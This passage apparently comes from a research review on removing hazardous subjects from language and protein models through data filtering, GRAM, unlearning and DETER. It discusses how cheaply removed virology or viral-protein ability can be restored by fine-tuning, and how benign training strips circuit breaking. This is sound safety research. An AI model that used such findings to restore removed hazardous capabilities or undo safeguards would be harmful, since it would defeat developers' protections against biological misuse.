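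The biology figures correspond to slowdowns of about 20-fold, 25-fold and 100-fold. Gradient masking removed the most biology. It harmed neighbouring subjects less than the strict filter did, but much more than the weak one. A developer who wants to keep medicine might prefer the weak filter, unless the biology it leaves in the model is dangerous enough to justify losing more medicine. The filters improved performance on other subjects because the freed training time went to them. Gradient masking was about as resistant to further training as the strict filter.

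### Several models from one training run

Filtering produces one restricted model per training run. A developer that also wants a full model for vetted users has to train a second one or teach the missing subject to the first. Gradient routing could supply both from one training run, with the model before deletion as the full version and the model after deletion as the restricted one.

In practice, improving one version makes the other worse. With the settings that removed biology best, Shilov and colleagues' model was poor at biology even before the deletion. An ordinary model could have matched it with 85% less computing power. When they loosened the masks and reserved more weights, an ordinary model needed 30% less computing power to match the full version, but the biology figure after deletion fell from 99% to 88%, below what either filter achieved.

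Roland and colleagues designed their system, GRAM, to produce several versions from the start. Each layer of the network has a large core and a small extra module for each restricted subject. If x is the input to the layer, E₁ the core and E₂ to E₅ the modules, the output is

output = E₁(x) + m₂E₂(x) + m₃E₃(x) + m₄E₄(x) + m₅E₅(x)

where each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. On text about a restricted subject, training always changes the matching module but changes the core only some of the time, half the time in their main experiment. Allowing some changes to the core helps the model learn the subject but separates it less cleanly. On general text, training occasionally switches on a random module, so that the core learns to work with or without one.

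The main test of GRAM used models with 800 million parameters and covered four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. The test compared five versions of the model, one with no modules and four with a single module each. Filtering would require a separate training run for each version, whereas GRAM needed one run for all five and came close to the filtered models on all the main measures. GRAM's modules can also work together, so four modules allow 16 combinations. With all four turned on, the model performed about as well on virology as it did with the virology module alone.

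Roland and colleagues also tried a simpler method. They trained a model without the restricted subjects, froze it, and fine-tuned a small add-on for each subject. This worked about as well as GRAM when they used one add-on at a time, but the model generally got worse when they combined several.

GRAM's advantage was clearer when only half of the training text was labelled. Each method's score is the fraction of an ordinary model's training that would give the same loss on the removed subjects, so a lower score means more thorough removal. GRAM scored 0.60, against 0.85 for both filtering and the add-ons. The other two methods treat unlabelled text as general text, so the shared weights learn the subject from it.

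A score of 0.60 means that the model predicts text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model does 60% of the way through training. The score stays high even when the labels are complete, so 0.60 isn't necessarily a failure. In an earlier test on children's stories, a model that had never trained on one of the topics still scored 0.65 on it, and GRAM scored 0.61. Most of what helps a model predict a story about one topic also appears in stories about others. In the 800-million-parameter test, the four restricted subjects together made up only about 1% of the text, so even an ordinary model had limited material for learning them in depth. The score is useful for comparing methods on the same data, but it can't show whether a model could still help someone with virology.

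A company that hosts its model could switch modules on for vetted users, much as it now relaxes its classifiers for them. A company that releases its model's weights could delete the modules first. GRAM still closely matched filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters. However, Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes, and the 5-billion-parameter GRAM model gave an anomalous result on the subject it was meant to keep. They have not tested how well the separation holds up when a developer trains the model to follow instructions, and they expect that no method can cleanly separate subjects that overlap heavily.

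## How further training brings a removed subject back

Anyone who has a model's weights can train it on the subject its developer removed. Researchers often measure resistance to this in training steps, in which the model reads a batch of text and its weights change slightly. Most safeguards that developers add after pretraining fail within several hundred steps, and some within a few dozen. The filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* lasted much longer. O'Brien and colleagues trained them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, and they still did worse on hazardous questions than the unfiltered model.

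The likely reason is that unlearning often only hides knowledge, as Deeb and Roger's retraining showed, whereas a filtered model has to learn the facts. The filtered model still has the kind of head start that Marosi and Antal measured.

The same difference appears when the training text is harmless. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on general text unrelated to biology, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous questions didn't change. Organisations routinely fine-tune open-weight models on their own documents, so a company using a circuit-broken model could remove the safeguard by accident. An attacker could also remove it without needing any hazardous text.

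Rathi and Radford found a smaller gap between filtering and unlearning. They fine-tuned their models on medical papers until each one predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with the medical words blanked out needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as a model that had unlearned medicine through RMU. A model trained without the medical documents needed only 1.5 times as many. How much better filtering works than unlearning therefore depends a good deal on how thorough the filter is.

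The RMU model started out much worse at predicting medical text than any of the filtered models, but most of that deficit disappeared almost as soon as fine-tuning began, while the filtered models improved gradually. A model's score just after an intervention is therefore not a reliable measure of how long the effect will last.

Filtering doesn't make every kind of unwanted behaviour hard to restore. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models that Maini and colleagues had trained on text with less toxic and harmful content, and these were not consistently harder to fine-tune into bad behaviour than unfiltered models. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that, after filtering, knowledge is harder to restore than tendencies are. A fact about a virus is precise and appears in few documents, so a filter can remove nearly all of its sources. Rudeness, or willingness to comply with a harmful request,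 needs no precise knowledge, and a model can pick it up from almost any text.

### Why many steps can still be cheap

Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning is a long test by the standards of this research, but it takes little computing. The 300 million tokens are about 0.06% of the 550 billion that O'Brien and colleagues used to pretrain each model. They acknowledge that someone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands more at little extra cost.

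In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. The four fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* took roughly 17 hours in total on two graphics processors, or about 8.5 processor-hours per run. They round this up to 10 and assume a price of $5 per processor-hour, which gives $50 for one run. At the same rate, pretraining the model would cost about $90,000.

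O'Brien and colleagues say their models resisted 10,000 steps of attack, while Maiwald and colleagues say that recovery takes up to 10,000 steps. If the models had not fully recovered by then, full recovery would cost more than the estimated $50. But even ten times as much training would cost only about $500, so the disagreement hardly affects the conclusion that computing power is not much of an obstacle for models of this size.

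Data and skill may be harder to get. The estimate assumes that suitable text has already been collected and that the attacker knows how to fine-tune a language model. O'Brien and colleagues think that good data could become the main bottleneck. Based on what WMDP cost to make, they suggest that collecting it could take tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert help. Truly dangerous text might be even harder to collect than the substitutes for it in WMDP. They add that little is known about how the effort spent on collecting data relates to how well a model learns from it.

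A developer could also use relearning to turn a filtered model into a full one for vetted users. Rathi and Radford expect this to be reasonably efficient for the developer but quite expensive for an adversary. The estimate for *Deep Ignorance* makes it doubtful that relearning would be expensive for an adversary at the model sizes tested so far, unless the adversary has trouble finding data.

### Protein models trained without viruses

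Getting the data to restore a removed subject is less of an obstacle with models built for biology. Scientists study and design proteins with protein language models, which process strings of amino acids much as a chatbot's model processes text. These models are smaller than those behind the leading chatbots, and their developers typically release the weights. The usual safeguard is to filter the pretraining data. According to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited this filtering to justify an open release.

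Maiwald and colleagues tested how well that justification holds. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, all with the design of a widely used family called ESM-2. One model of each size learned from the full collection of proteins, and others from filtered versions. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, about 4.8% of the collection. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, about 0.11%. They then compared the models on three tasks:

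- predicting amino acids that the researchers had hidden from the model;
- ranking mutations by their effect on a protein, checked against laboratory measurements;
- predicting which distant parts of a protein's chain touch when it folds, using a probe of the model's internal activity.

Filtering made at least the larger models worse at all three tasks on viral proteins, and the damage grew with model size. The score on the mutation task is a rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means one unrelated to the truth. From the smallest model to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering, but by only 0.071, about a third as much, when viral proteins were left out of training. On other proteins, the filtered and unfiltered models both gained about 0.23.

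The side effects were very small. The loss on hidden amino acids in non-viral proteins changed by at most 0.008. On the folding task, some filtered models did slightly better on non-viral proteins than the unfiltered models.

The broadest filter removed 42 times as many proteins as the narrowest but did only somewhat more damage to viral prediction. At 650 million parameters, the narrowest filter raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.102 and the broadest by 0.161, so the typical probability the model gave to the correct amino acid fell by about 10% and 15%, respectively.

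These averages also combine very different results for different viral families. In the 3-billion-parameter model trained without viral proteins, retroviruses alone accounted for more than three quarters of the measured damage to amino-acid prediction. The unfiltered models predicted this family best, so performance on it had the most room to fall. On the mutation task, some other families showed almost no change. A developer who looked only at the average might wrongly conclude that the filter protects against viruses in general.

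The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins. They counted a model as recovered on a task once it matched the unfiltered model of the same size. The slowest recovery, on amino-acid prediction at 3 billion parameters, took 12 to 20 hours on a single processor and cost $47 to $79. The two smallest models had recovered by the first check.

Recovering the viral knowledge had little effect on how well the models handled other proteins. At 650 million parameters, the loss on non-viral proteins rose by 0.011 to 0.026, which is more than filtering had changed it but less than a tenth of the gap in viral loss that recovery closed. The recovered knowledge also seemed as useful as the original. When the researchers trained recovered and unfiltered models further on laboratory measurements, the two ended within 0.001 of each other on new viral tests.

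Training on harmless data restored more of the removed ability here than in *Deep Ignorance*. When Maiwald and colleagues trained a filtered model on measurements of non-viral proteins alone, its correlation on viral ones rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score. Practice at ranking mutations probably carries over from one kind of protein to another, whereas a language model learns little about virology from general text. But the same training also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed 0.091 ahead.

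The prices don't include the work of finding and preparing the sequences. Maiwald and colleagues think this is reasonable for proteins, because most of the relevant data is public. They see some hope in controlling the data instead. When they filtered out only some viral families, the models got worse mostly at those families, which suggests that data on one family is a poor substitute for data on another. A developer or database that restricted access to data on the most worrying families might therefore make relearning harder, though data that is already public would be difficult to withdraw.

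The study has several limits. Because training protein models is expensive, the researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, all with the same design. They also trained their models for fewer steps than ESM-2, and the effect of filtering was still growing when they stopped. They tried only one kind of attack, and others may need fewer resources. The tests measure how well the models predict viral proteins, and no benchmark converts this skill into a risk of harm.

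*The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, reports that an ability filtered out of one genome model, a model that reads DNA, returned after under an hour of further training on a single processor. However, the model's predictions remain too unreliable for dependable misuse.

### Whether larger models recover more easily

Maiwald and colleagues and Rathi and Radford agree that filtering does more damage to larger models. They disagree about what happens to recovery. Both express it as a share of the original training:

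share = tokens needed for recovery / tokens used in pretraining

Rathi and Radford found that this share falls as models grow from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. It falls faster for unlearned models than for filtered ones, so filtering's relative advantage increases. Maiwald and colleagues found that the share rises with model size, and they note that this conflicts with Rathi and Radford's result.

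Rathi and Radford followed the common practice of giving larger models more training text, roughly in proportion to their number of parameters, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same 315 billion tokens. Their recovery figures are therefore shares of different totals. Suppose the number of tokens needed for recovery scales as Nᵃ, where N is the number of parameters. The share then scales as Nᵃ⁻¹ if the training budget grows in proportion to N, and as Nᵃ if the budget is fixed. If a is between 0 and 1, the share falls as models get larger with the growing budget and rises with the fixed one, even though the attacker needs the same number of tokens in both cases.

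The protein results partly fit this explanation. The computing needed for recovery on amino-acid prediction rose from 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs at 150 million parameters to 4.1–4.6 at 650 million. An exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. Part of that rise occurred because a larger model uses more operations per token, but the 650-million-parameter model also needed about 2 to 4 times as many tokens. This puts *a* between roughly 0.5 and 0.9. At 3 billion parameters, the computing needed rose to 14–24 exaFLOPs, but the computing per token was 4.1 times that of the 650-million-parameter model. The number of tokens could therefore have gone up by 40% or down by a quarter, so on this task a rise in tokens is well supported only between the two smaller models.

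The training budget probably isn't the whole explanation. It affects the numerator too, since a model trained on more text learns more of the subject, which raises the level the filtered model has to reach. In more recent work on text, Glarou and Jaggi (2026, *DETER*) filtered medical documents out of the training data of four language models and measured how many tokens of medical papers each needed to catch up. The number fell from 0.13 million at 113 million parameters to 0.10 million at 1.03 billion. For these models, a is slightly below zero, so the share would have fallen even with a fixed budget.

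Proteins and text may behave differently. Maiwald and colleagues had expected larger models to recover from fewer tokens, because larger models learn more from each one. Their larger models did learn faster, but filtering had also left them further behind, so they needed more tokens to recover. In text, the gap may grow more slowly with model size, because a language model can learn much of the wording and background of medicine from the rest of its training text. The models also differ in design. The protein models fill in hidden amino acids using the sequence on both sides, while the language models predict each token only from the tokens before it. No experiment has yet varied the design, the data and the training budget separately.

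For someone deciding whether to release a model, the total computing an attacker needs is more important than the share. That total seems to rise with model size in both kinds of model. The largest of Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models needed slightly fewer tokens than the smallest but about nine times as much computing per token, so the total rose about sevenfold. Maiwald and colleagues think the computing needed could become a substantial obstacle to attackers of much larger models. It would still probably be a tiny fraction of what the developer used for training.

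### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi's method, DETER, combines filtering with training against the subject during pretraining. They removed the most strongly medical documents, which made up 20% of the training tokens, and kept the top quarter of these as a forget set. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the remaining text, they ran one step of gradient ascent on the forget set.

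Gradient ascent tends to ruin a finished model, but here it did limited damage. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that the two kinds of training complement each other, because gradient ascent works against medical predictions while ordinary training supports useful predictions elsewhere. They also tried six gentler or more specific ways to suppress medicine, such as training the model to imitate a weaker one, but none gave a better balance between resistance and general ability.

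The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model needed before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The RMU models had also gone through document filtering.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering and RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
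| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, bringing the removed subject back took more than 20 times as many training tokens with DETER as with document filtering alone, and about 9 times as many as with token filtering. DETER's advantage grew with model size, even though Glarou and Jaggi used weaker suppression on the largest model to protect its general ability.

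DETER makes the model worse at neighbouring subjects. At 1.03 billion parameters, it raised the loss on correct answers to biology exam questions by 0.59 relative to the unfiltered model, compared with 0.44 for document filtering, 1.01 for token filtering and 1.13 for RMU. On exams in other subjects, DETER raised the loss by 0.16, about the same as RMU and more than the 0.03 for document filtering.

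The timing of the suppression also affects how well it works. Starting it 60% of the way through pretraining made medicine harder to relearn than starting at the beginning, but did more harm to biology. In a 521-million-parameter model, starting at the beginning kept about 85% of the resistance to relearning that a late start gave, and did less harm. Glarou and Jaggi suspect that early in training, a model has not yet separated what it uses for medicine from what it uses elsewhere, and that larger models may separate them sooner.

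One comparison by Glarou and Jaggi gives another reason not to judge a safeguard by its immediate effect. The optimiser, which turns gradients into changes to the weights, keeps running averages of past gradients. In a pair of 113-million-parameter models, one kept separate averages for ordinary training and suppression, while the other used shared averages for both. Sharing raised the model's loss on medical papers by 13.83, compared with 0.75 for separate averages, so it looked far more effective. But nearly all of the extra loss vanished in the first few steps of fine-tuning, and the model was slightly easier to restore than the one with separate averages. Sharing also badly damaged the model's knowledge of biology.

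The 20-fold figure applies only to predicting medical papers. On medical exam questions, DETER had lost its advantage over token filtering by the end of the longest attacks, though it still did better than document filtering. The experiments used medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous subjects, and Glarou and Jaggi pretrained only one model for each setting, so the growth with size may not extend to hazardous subjects or larger models. They also did not adjust the comparison for the extra computing that suppression uses.

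Every model in the study was easy to restore in absolute terms. The largest needed 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning, about 0.01% of its pretraining total. That much fine-tuning would cost about four cents at the prices Maiwald and colleagues assume, using the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The *Deep Ignorance* models, which did not have suppression of this kind, withstood more than 100 times as many tokens, but they were larger, had been trained on far more text and were tested on factual questions. Token counts from the two studies are not comparable, because a model can probably learn to predict the style and vocabulary of medical papers long before it has learned much medicine.

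## What the rest of the training data teaches about a missing subject

A filtered model's head start in relearning its missing subject can come from text that the filter missed or from text that it rightly kept but that implies what it removed. A better filter would help only with the missed text.

### French from scraps and cities from distances

GPT-2 is an early example of a model learning from text that a filter missed. Radford, Wu and colleagues trained it on about 8 million web pages after deliberately removing non-English pages (*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, 2019). They then showed it some pairs of English and French sentences and had it translate more. It scored 11.5 from French into English on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one. The best system that had learned without translated examples scored 33.5. GPT-2 scored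 only 5 from English into French, slightly worse than replacing each word with its nearest equivalent.

The researchers were surprised that GPT-2 could translate French at all, so they searched its training text for French. They found about 10 megabytes in 40 gigabytes, or 0.025%, including quotations in English pages, some with a translation beside them. Earlier projects had commonly used about 500 times as much French. GPT-2 probably translated better into English than into French because it only had to recognise the French and could already write good English.

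Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model can infer something that no document states. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on the distances and directions between real cities and five places with meaningless labels, such as "City 50337" for Paris. No example identified the hidden cities, and every city in the examples was at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden one. When asked afterwards which city a label stood for, the models named the right one 56% of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning and with none of the distances in the prompt. They could also use what they had inferred to answer other questions. When asked what people eat in the hidden city, with foods from neighbouring countries as alternatives, they gave the correct food a probability of 57%.

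In another task, the models saw individual flips of a biased coin. It takes at least 122 flips to tell with 90% confidence whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. In 22 of 24 training runs, the researchers could tell from GPT-3.5's answers which of the two coins it had seen.

This kind of inference is called out-of-context reasoning because the evidence is in the training data, not the prompt. Treutlein and colleagues found it unreliable. Results varied between runs and with the wording of the question, and the models did poorly when they had to identify a mixture of two mathematical functions. The researchers thought models of the time were unlikely to manage the much more complex inferences that would matter for safety. Their fine-tuning data also made the task easier in one respect, since it contained thousands of examples about a few hidden facts and little else.

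In the 2024 experiments, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to compare them. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) found a similar difference between large and small models. GPT-4o could work out which of several invented chatbots, described earlier in its training, had produced a set of examples, but the smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of this. So the 2024 results may understate what current models can infer.

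A model that makes more inferences may also make more mistakes. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, taught five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters which cities a set of invented people lived in. For a fifth of the people, the training data also gave a second fact linked to the city. The researchers then asked the models for everyone else's second fact. When the link was real, such as living in Paris and speaking French, the models nearly always ranked the right answer first among ten candidates. But they also learned links with no basis, such as one between a person's country and the programming language they use. For four of the five models, the answer that fitted an invented link had an average rank between 0.15 and 2.10, where 0 is first and guessing would average 4.5. The models needed as few as four examples of each link.

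Sometimes the unfounded inference is much broader. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reports that Betley and colleagues trained a model to give nineteenth-century names for birds, and it began to act in general as if it belonged to that century. A model that filled gaps in its knowledge of virology by such associations would therefore mix true and false claims, and a novice might be unable to tell them apart.

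### Chess models that never saw a check

Treutlein and colleagues planted evidence for a hidden fact. In November 2026, Marosi and Antal ran an experiment closer to data filtering. They took ordinary training data, withheld the training signal for one skill, and measured how much of the skill the models learned anyway.

Their main example is how a chess player responds to check. A player whose king is under attack must immediately move the king, capture the attacker or block its path. The researchers trained models to predict the next move in human games. At the roughly 7% of positions where a player was in check, they left the moves in the text but excluded some or all of the predictions from the loss. They did the same for skills in four other kinds of data: Othello games, molecules written as strings of characters, artificial languages made of nested brackets, and web text.

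Models also get better at a skill just by getting better at everything else. To account for this, Marosi and Antal compared models with the same background loss, meaning the prediction loss on everything except the withheld skill. Small chess models that trained on only 10% of the replies to check reached a given level of skill only after their background loss had fallen by a further 0.40. Removing the same number of random moves caused no delay. The delay was nearly constant from 9.7 million to 3 billion parameters, so researchers could use small models to predict it for larger ones.

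The models in these experiments could still read the replies, though they were not trained to predict them. Marosi and Antal therefore trained another set of models, with 9.7 to 163 million parameters, only on games without a check. They tested these models at the first check of games that were not in the training data.

| Measure at a first check | Models that never saw a check | Fully trained models |
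|---|---|---|
| Ranked the move actually played first among the legal replies | 65–68% | 68–71% |
| Probability given to legal moves | 45–52% | 85–91% |
| Preferred the legal move on both boards of a matched pair | 65–78% | 93–97% |

The missing training made little difference to how well the models chose among legal replies, which is what the first row measures. They kept about 90% of the full models' advantage over picking a legal reply at random, which would match the player's move 29% of the time. But in this test, something else had already ruled out the illegal moves. The second row tests whether a model knows that it has to respond to the check, and there the models did much worse, giving about half of their probability to illegal moves.

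The matched pairs come closest to testing the rule itself. Each pair has two boards and the same two moves, but the move that is legal on one board is illegal on the other. A model that ignored the board would never prefer the legal move on both. The models that never saw a check preferred the legal move on both boards in 65% of pairs at the smallest size and 78% at the largest, so they had learned part of the rule, and larger models had learned more of it.

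The models probably learned it from related situations. Even in a game without checks, players never move the king onto a square that an enemy piece attacks, or move away a piece that is shielding it. When Marosi and Antal also withheld the training signal for positions like these, the estimated contribution of the rest of the data fell by 63%. Withholding it for random positions reduced the contribution by at most 33%. A developer could likewise filter out material related to a hazardous subject as well as the subject itself, but often wants to keep the related material.

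The rest of the training data gives little or no help with some skills. In the notation for molecules, a digit marks where a ring of atoms closes. A model that had never been trained to predict these digits gave the correct one a probability of 0.0004 and usually wrote another atom instead.

### What a few remaining examples are worth

Filters always miss something, so it matters how much a model learns from a small share of the original examples. Marosi and Antal derived a rule for this. It uses odds, which are the probability of a correct answer divided by the probability of an incorrect one. If f is the share of the skill's examples that remain in training, then for models with the same background loss

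odds(f) = f × odds(1) + (1 − f) × odds(0)

Suppose a fully trained model has odds of 9, a probability of 90%, and a model trained without any of the examples has odds of 0.5, or 33%. With a tenth of the examples, the odds would be 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.35, or about 57%. Removing the first nine tenths of the examples would therefore lower the probability by 33 percentage points, and removing the last tenth would lower it by another 24.

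The rule follows from a simple picture of learning. Imagine that a model treats a group of positions as alike and predicts each move as often as it occurred in training for that group. The skill's own examples supply 17 legal moves and no illegal ones. Similar positions elsewhere in the data supply 1 move that would be legal here and 2 that would not. With all the skill's examples, the odds of a legal move are 18 to 2, or 9. With none, they are 1 to 2, or 0.5. With a tenth, they are 2.7 to 2, or 1.35, which matches the rule. This assumes that removing examples doesn't change which positions the model treats as alike.

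The rule worked very well for chess when the researchers simplified it by assuming that the rest of the data helps equally at every position. Using only the results for models trained on all or none of the examples, it predicted the odds for 15 models trained on some of them with a typical error of about 4%. When the researchers used separate odds for each position, the typical error rose to about 20%. The simplified rule also worked for country capitals in 7-billion-parameter web-text models, where its error was less than half the difference between two training runs of the same design.

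The simple rule was less accurate elsewhere. Its predicted odds were typically off by a factor of 1.3 to 2.2 for five skills in Othello, molecules and web text, and by a factor of 5.5 for a sixth, in the bracket languages. Marosi and Antal could describe these skills only by fitting extra parameters to the results, so the simple rule probably isn't a safe way to predict what a leaky filter would do to a subject like virology.

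### Why the gap widens while closing it gets cheaper

Marosi and Antal then returned the withheld examples and continued training. Starting from the latest stage of each training run, chess models trained without any replies to check learned to give legal moves a probability of 60% with 0.10% to 0.78% as many tokens as a new model of the same size needed. Including 50 preparatory steps on other data, they needed 3.1% to 7.5% as many. In the first million tokens, one model mostly learned to stop ignoring the check. It had already learned how to rank the legal moves, so its ranking hardly changed. The model of molecules learned even faster, raising the probability of the correct ring-closing digit from 0.0004 to 0.36 in two training steps.

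A trained model might be quicker to learn anything, not just chess. To check, the researchers made a control rule by scrambling the correct replies in a fixed way, so that each move stood for another. New models took about as long to learn this rule as the real one. Models already trained on the rest of the data needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens for the scrambled rule as for the real one, so much of their head start was specific to chess. But the well-trained models still learned the scrambled rule with only about 12% of the tokens a new model needed (16 times 0.78%), so some of the head start was general.

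The researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter models without the signal for capitals and restored it at six stages. The models needed fewer tokens to learn capitals when the researchers restored the signal later in training. The percentages compare the tokens each model needed with the tokens a model trained on capitals from the start needed to reach the same level.

| Tokens read before capitals returned | First model | Second model |
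|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1.1 billion (three stages) | not reached after 36% | not reached after 36% |
| 1.5 billion | 15% | 22% |
| 2.1 billion | 11% | 12% |
| 3.4 billion | 1.8% | 1.1% |

In a control, scrambled capitals were 1.3 times as hard to learn as the real ones for a new model, and 12 times as hard for the first model at its last stage.

The gap between filtered and unfiltered models can grow even as the filtered model improves. As the chess models' background loss fell from 2.8 to 1.85, the odds of a legal reply rose fivefold in the fully trained model but only 1.5-fold in the model trained without replies to check. If the odds started at 9 and 0.5 (90% and 33%), they would end at 45 and 0.75 (98% and 43%). The ratio between the odds would grow from 18 to 60, but the gap in percentage points would barely change. A filter can therefore seem to become more effective when measured by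 odds but not when measured by percentage points.

Both trends occur because general progress lets a model learn more from each example of the skill. The fully trained model has those examples and pulls ahead, while the other model can't benefit until they are restored, when it needs fewer of them to catch up. Similarly, skipping statistics may leave a strong mathematics student further behind equally strong classmates than it would leave a weak student behind weak ones, but the strong student will need fewer lessons to catch up.

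Marosi and Antal measured this by comparing the level they wanted a model to reach with that of a fully trained model at the same stage of general progress. Each time the fully trained model's odds exceeded the target by another factor of 2.7, the training needed to acquire the skill fell about tenfold in chess and web text and about fourfold in molecules. This would explain why, in Rathi and Radford's study, filtering did more damage to larger models, yet those models needed a smaller share of their original training to recover.

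A model's own test score was a poor guide to how much training it would need to learn the missing subject. Among 207 cases where the model started close to the lowest possible score, the score correctly predicted which of two would need less training only 53% of the time. The comparison with a fully trained model was correct 85% of the time. Two filtered models could therefore both fail a virology exam and still differ greatly in how quickly they would learn virology.

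### From single skills to a whole subject

Replying to check is a narrow skill that follows from rules that apply in every game a chess model trains on. A subject like virology consists of many skills and a very large number of facts. Marosi and Antal came closest to testing a whole subject at scale with Rust, a programming language. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on web text with 97% of the Rust removed, then continued training it on unfiltered text.

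At the start of this further training, the model predicted 52% of Rust terms correctly, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model. It closed half of that gap after 9.4 million tokens, or 2.1% of what the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. Closing three quarters of the gap took 3.4%, and closing nine tenths took 13%. But the filter had left some Rust in the original data. Including that Rust, the model had trained on 28% as much Rust as the unfiltered model when it closed half of the gap, so the reduction in training data was much smaller than it first appears.

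The model took longer to learn to write working programs than to predict terms. When the unfiltered text returned, 18% of its attempts at short Rust functions compiled, meaning they were valid enough to run, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. After 126 million tokens, long after the model had closed three quarters of the gap in predicting terms, still only 20% compiled. After 500 million tokens, 37% did, compared with 41% for the unfiltered model.

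Marosi and Antal also trained 12 smaller models, each without any astronomy documents, Rust or Chinese. Eleven of them closed half of the gap using 1.9% to 7.5% as much text from the missing subject as an unfiltered model had needed. This share showed no trend between 20 and 300 million parameters, so Marosi and Antal's evidence that relearning takes less data as models improve comes from single skills. Rathi and Radford, however, did see the share fall with model size for a whole subject, medicine.

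Learning one part of a subject may also do little for the rest. The researchers trained a chess model that had never seen a check on about 3,000 replies to knight checks, which a player can't block. The probability it gave to legal moves rose from 57% to 90% for new knight checks but fell from 39% to 35% in positions where blocking was the only legal reply, just as it did after the same amount of training on ordinary moves. If virology is divided up in a similar way, someone would need text on each part to restore the whole subject.

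In chess, models that had never trained on replies to check needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to acquire the skill as models that had learned it and then lost it, whether through unlearning or a period of training without it. In web text the ratio was only 0.8 to 2.7, but there unlearning had not reduced the skill to the level of a model that never had it.

The Rust result seems to conflict with *Deep Ignorance*, where filtered models still lagged after training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Marosi and Antal point out that the Rust model's further training was much larger relative to its pretraining, up to 13% of it. However, that further training used general web text, and only about 1.1 million of its 500 million tokens (about 0.2%) were Rust. The Rust model was therefore trained on far less text about the missing subject than the *Deep Ignorance* models were.

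The subjects may explain more of the difference. Much of what a programmer needs for Rust carries over from other programming languages, which the filter left in the training data. Many facts about a particular virus can't be inferred from the rest of biology, so a model has to learn them from text that states them. The tests differed too, and the Rust model had trained on less than 4 billion tokens before its missing text was added back, compared with 550 billion for the *Deep Ignorance* models. Nobody has yet run the same experiment on both a mostly factual subject and a mostly skill-based one, in models trained for as long as commercial ones.

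## Whether models can work out missing knowledge by reasoning

Marosi and Antal's chess models learned part of the rule for check during training, without ever seeing a check. A model could also fill a gap later, while answering a question, by reasoning from the science its developer did not remove. If models become good enough at this, removing every document on a subject will not stop them from reasoning about it.

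### The case for rederivation

Soon after O'Brien and colleagues published *Deep Ignorance*, critics of data filtering objected that a model could work out the missing knowledge by reasoning. The people who first developed each dangerous technology started from the general science of their day, which is now in textbooks that no developer wants to remove from the training data. A model that has read those textbooks and reasons as well as those people could reach the same results. The developer can't solve this by weakening the model's reasoning, because the model uses the same reasoning to find a bug in a program or explain an odd laboratory result.

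The model may also have an easier task than the original discoverers did. News reports, novels and history books mention dangerous technologies and roughly what they do, so a model that never read a technical account could still know that they exist. Knowing this rules out many dead ends. A user also doesn't have to name the subject, because asking about the desired effect may be enough.

The earlier example of the kidneys shows how short the path can be. When the level of a substance in the blood is steady, the body removes it as fast as it comes in:

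intake = clearance × level

If damaged kidneys halve the clearance of a substance, its level doubles unless intake also halves. This is the basic rule for adjusting a drug dose, though it can be stated without mentioning drugs or patients.

Some missing facts can't be worked out by reasoning. To give a patient a drug, a doctor needs to know how much of it the kidneys and the liver each clear, and at what level it becomes toxic. Those numbers had to be measured, because they could have been different without contradicting anything in a biology textbook. Much of virology also depends on facts that have to be measured.

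Some knowledge isn't in any text. Laboratory work depends on skills that people pick up by watching and practising, and a novice with correct written instructions may still fail. This limits the harm a model can do, but it is a weak argument for filtering, because those skills are missing from unfiltered training data too.

A second reply is that the first discoverers often needed years, colleagues and equipment, so a model that could repeat their work in principle might still need far more time and resources than it has. How much work this takes depends mostly on how often the model can check its progress. Suppose a result takes ten steps and the model has a 10% chance of getting each one right. It needs about 100 attempts at single steps, ten for each, if it can check each step before going on, but about 10 billion attempts at the whole sequence if it can check only the finished result.

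The last reply is that language models are much better at recalling ideas than at coming up with new ones. This was a reasonable claim about the models of 2025, and the critics of *Deep Ignorance* accepted it, but they were worried about later models. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models were weak reasoners, so their failure to work out the missing biology is weak evidence of how a stronger model would do.

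### Older proposals and their authors' doubts

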